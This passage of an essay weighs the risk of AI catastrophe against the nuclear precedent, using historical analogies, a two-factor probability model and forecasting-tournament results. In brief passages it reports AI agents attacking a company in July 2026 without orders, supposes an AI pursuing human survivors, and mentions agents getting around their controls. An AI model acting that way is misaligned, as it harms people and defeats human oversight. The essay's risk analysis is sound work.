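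One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population by the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. Officials feared a repeat of 1918, although the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been much milder. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

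Preparing for the worst was reasonable when nobody could rule it out. The officials' mistake was to commit themselves without deciding what would change their minds. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked what new evidence should lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and he never got a proper answer. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" about every presumption.

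Another political scientist, Yuen Foong Khong, examined the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in *Analogies at War* (1992). He concluded that policymakers used historical comparisons to make those decisions, not just to sell them to the public. The most influential comparison was with the Korean War, which made intervention look winnable, though the memory of China's entry into that war made President Johnson's advisers wary of heavier bombing. Khong found that policymakers tended to choose precedents for their surface resemblance and to keep them when colleagues pointed out differences. In 1964 George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected to little effect that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion by a regular army, while South Vietnam had no stable government and was not fighting a conventional war.

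Khong's findings suggest that listing differences is not enough, because people attached to a comparison will keep relying on it after reading the list. A forecaster can guard against this by asking which number each difference should change, and in which direction.

Zaidi and Dafoe list similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI. Both technologies grew out of fast-moving, complex science, both set states against each other, and influential people thought both might threaten human survival. But private companies lead the development of AI, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. Accidents are probably harder to prevent with AI because the systems are complex and adaptive. Governments also find AI harder to monitor, and may have to act before any disaster as vivid as Hiroshima has shown them the danger. All of these differences concern the chance of release, and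 most suggest it is higher for AI.

Only one difference on Zaidi and Dafoe's list bears mainly on capacity. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons bring it little extra advantage, but they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having. A few differences favour AI. In 2021, they thought the great powers knew one another better, and had less sharply opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1945.

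### A calculation with two factors

Because the comparison works differently for capacity and release, it helps to give each its own number. Let *s* be the chance that AI raises capacity above the record during some period, and let *u* be the chance of release during that period if it does. Then

added risk = s × u

| | u = 5% | u = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **s = 10%** | 0.5% | 2% |
| **s = 50%** | 2.5% | 10% |

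These numbers illustrate how moderate disagreements multiply into a large one, and are not estimates of the real risk. The top left and bottom right cells differ fivefold in *s* and fourfold in *u*, so they differ twentyfold in the risk.

The product is the chance that somebody or something releases a capacity to kill more people than any past disaster. The actual death toll could still be far lower, as it was in 1945. If only one such release in five killed that many people, a 10 percent chance of release would mean a 2 percent chance of a record death toll.

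Averaging the factors separately before multiplying them can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will advance slowly, with *s* at 10 percent and *u* at 5 percent, or quickly, with *s* at 50 percent and *u* at 20 percent. The average of the two products is 5.25 percent, but multiplying the average *s* (30 percent) by the average *u* (12.5 percent) gives 3.75 percent. The second figure is too low because it ignores the chance that both factors are high together. That seems quite likely, since the same advances would make AI systems more powerful and better at acting on their own.

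People who ask for "conservative" inputs may mean opposite things. Ord recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. According to Ord, AI developers and safety researchers had the same misunderstanding at a conference in 2015. A conservative value for *s* could therefore be 1 percent or 50 percent. It is clearer to use a best guess in the formula and apply caution when deciding how to respond to the result.

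### How far the bomb moves each factor

The bomb affects *s* as an existence proof. How much that is worth depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Let *w* be the chance, in the forecaster's mind, that some general law prevents any technology from raising capacity above the record. If there is no such law, let the chance for AI be *s*₀. Then, before learning about the bomb,

s = (1 − w) × s₀

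The bomb refutes the law, so *w* falls to zero and *s* rises to *s*₀. This multiplies *s* by 1/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the probability given to the law before the bomb. The estimate doubles for someone who had given the law a 50 percent chance and rises by about 5 percent for someone who had given it a 5 percent chance.

Almost everyone alive today learned about the bomb before forming an opinion about the limits of technology, so most people's estimates already include it. Raising an estimate whenever somebody mentions the Manhattan Project would count the same evidence again. The existence proof also doesn't change *s*₀, so evidence for that number has to come from AI.

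Another method, based on the list of feared technologies, gives a similar answer. If none of six technologies has raised capacity above the record, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 12.5 percent chance of doing so. Adding the bomb makes the count one of seven and raises the estimate to 22 percent, which is not quite double.

The record of non-use since 1945 bears on *u*, but only if people hold and use AI much as they have held and used the bomb, with a few governments in charge, a person making each decision and everyone afraid of retaliation. Let *m* be the chance that AI turns out like that. Call the chance of release *b* if it does and *c* if it doesn't:

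u = m × b + (1 − m) × c

Suppose, again as an illustration, that *b* is 5 percent and *c* is 30 percent. Then *u* is 7.5 percent if *m* is 90 percent, and 25 percent if *m* is 20 percent. If the forecaster halves *b* because 81 years have passed without a nuclear attack, *u* falls by almost a third in the first case, to 5.25 percent, but only to 24.5 percent in the second.

Much therefore depends on *m*, and recent events are a reason to keep it fairly low. Developers publish open-weight models within months of the leading closed ones, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without anyone ordering them to. Neither has a parallel in the history of nuclear weapons. But *m* could be high for the most dangerous systems if governments took control of them and kept people in charge of their use.

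### What forecasters said in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including 89 superforecasters, spent four months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death within five years of more than 10 percent of the people alive, which today would be about 800 million people, well above the toll of any past disaster. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median estimates for 2100 were as follows:

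| | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one from AI, but extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The ratios of their median forecasts suggest that they expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants argued that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the southern hemisphere, whereas an AI system with the goal of eliminating people could keep looking for survivors. Others replied that it would have little reason to pursue people in remote places.

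Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are further apart. He gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) within a century, and AI a 1 in 10 chance. So someone can believe that nuclear weapons began a new age of danger and still think AI is a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Participants disagreed about how to use the nuclear record even to estimate the risk of nuclear war. Most took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe. Some counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, while others excluded those uses as products of an exceptional war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

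*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other side's views much when they discussed these disagreements, despite payments for persuasive arguments. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

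### How those forecasts have aged

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters at 2.3 percent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

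Being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't prove that they were wrong about the danger, but the two are connected. In a survey that closed in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the same definition of an AI catastrophe and asked AI experts how likely one was under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers.

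| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the underestimate of progress matters. The weighted risk by 2100 is 3.6 percent if rapid progress has a 20 percent chance and 6.8 percent if it has a 60 percent chance, so tripling the chance of rapid progress nearly doubles the risk. This is only a guide, because medians don't strictly combine this way.

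Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. The 2026 experts therefore think AI could pose a greater risk than nuclear war and every other danger combined, but only if it advances quickly. Their 10 percent estimate for AI under rapid progress is slightly lower than the 12 percent that experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members, so this isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. The 2026 panel also answered a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed some members' views about the chance of release.

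The institute published no new superforecaster estimate for a catastrophe on this scale, but it asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 percent chance and the median expert 62 percent. Superforecasters evidently consider some harm from AI likely, although in 2022, at least, they doubted that it would become enormous.

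### Are the numbers too soft to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can derive probabilities from past cases and physicists from tested theories, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither and mostly report feelings as numbers.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent if people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. In a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees suggested that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the institute's tournament didn't test it. People who gave high estimates for AI also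 tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the variation probably reflects how anxious or calm they are in general.

Another problem is that quoting a figure for catastrophic risk without its definition of "catastrophic" misinforms people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged that 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That sounds far more alarming than the institute's 1 percent by 2030, but according to the news report *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

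Combining forecasts can reduce some of the error. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that combinations have performed well and are most valuable when the methods differ enough that their errors don't coincide. Averaging the estimates of a hundred people who have all read the same few estimates of AI risk won't help much. Combining a base rate from a list of technologies, a calculation from specific mechanisms and a panel's judgment would probably be better.

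The objection applies to nuclear weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute collected six estimates of the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from nuclear war over roughly a century, and they range from 0.005 to 1.58 percent, more than a 300-fold difference. Governments have had to make decisions about nuclear weapons despite that uncertainty. A government that declines to estimate the risk from AI still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were close to zero.

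Rough estimates are most useful for finding out where people disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the concerned group put it at about 20 percent. A sceptic could reach 0.1 percent by multiplying an *s* of 5 percent by a *u* of 2 percent, and a concerned person could reach 20 percent with 50 and 40 percent. The 200-fold gap would then consist of two separate disagreements, tenfold over *s* and twentyfold over *u*, and different evidence would bear on each.

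They could also answer Alexander's question in advance. If careful trials showed that novices still couldn't make a dangerous pathogen with help from the best AI, the concerned group should lower *s*. If agents in ordinary use kept getting around the controls on them, the sceptics should raise *u*. Another year without a nuclear attack should barely change either group's estimate.
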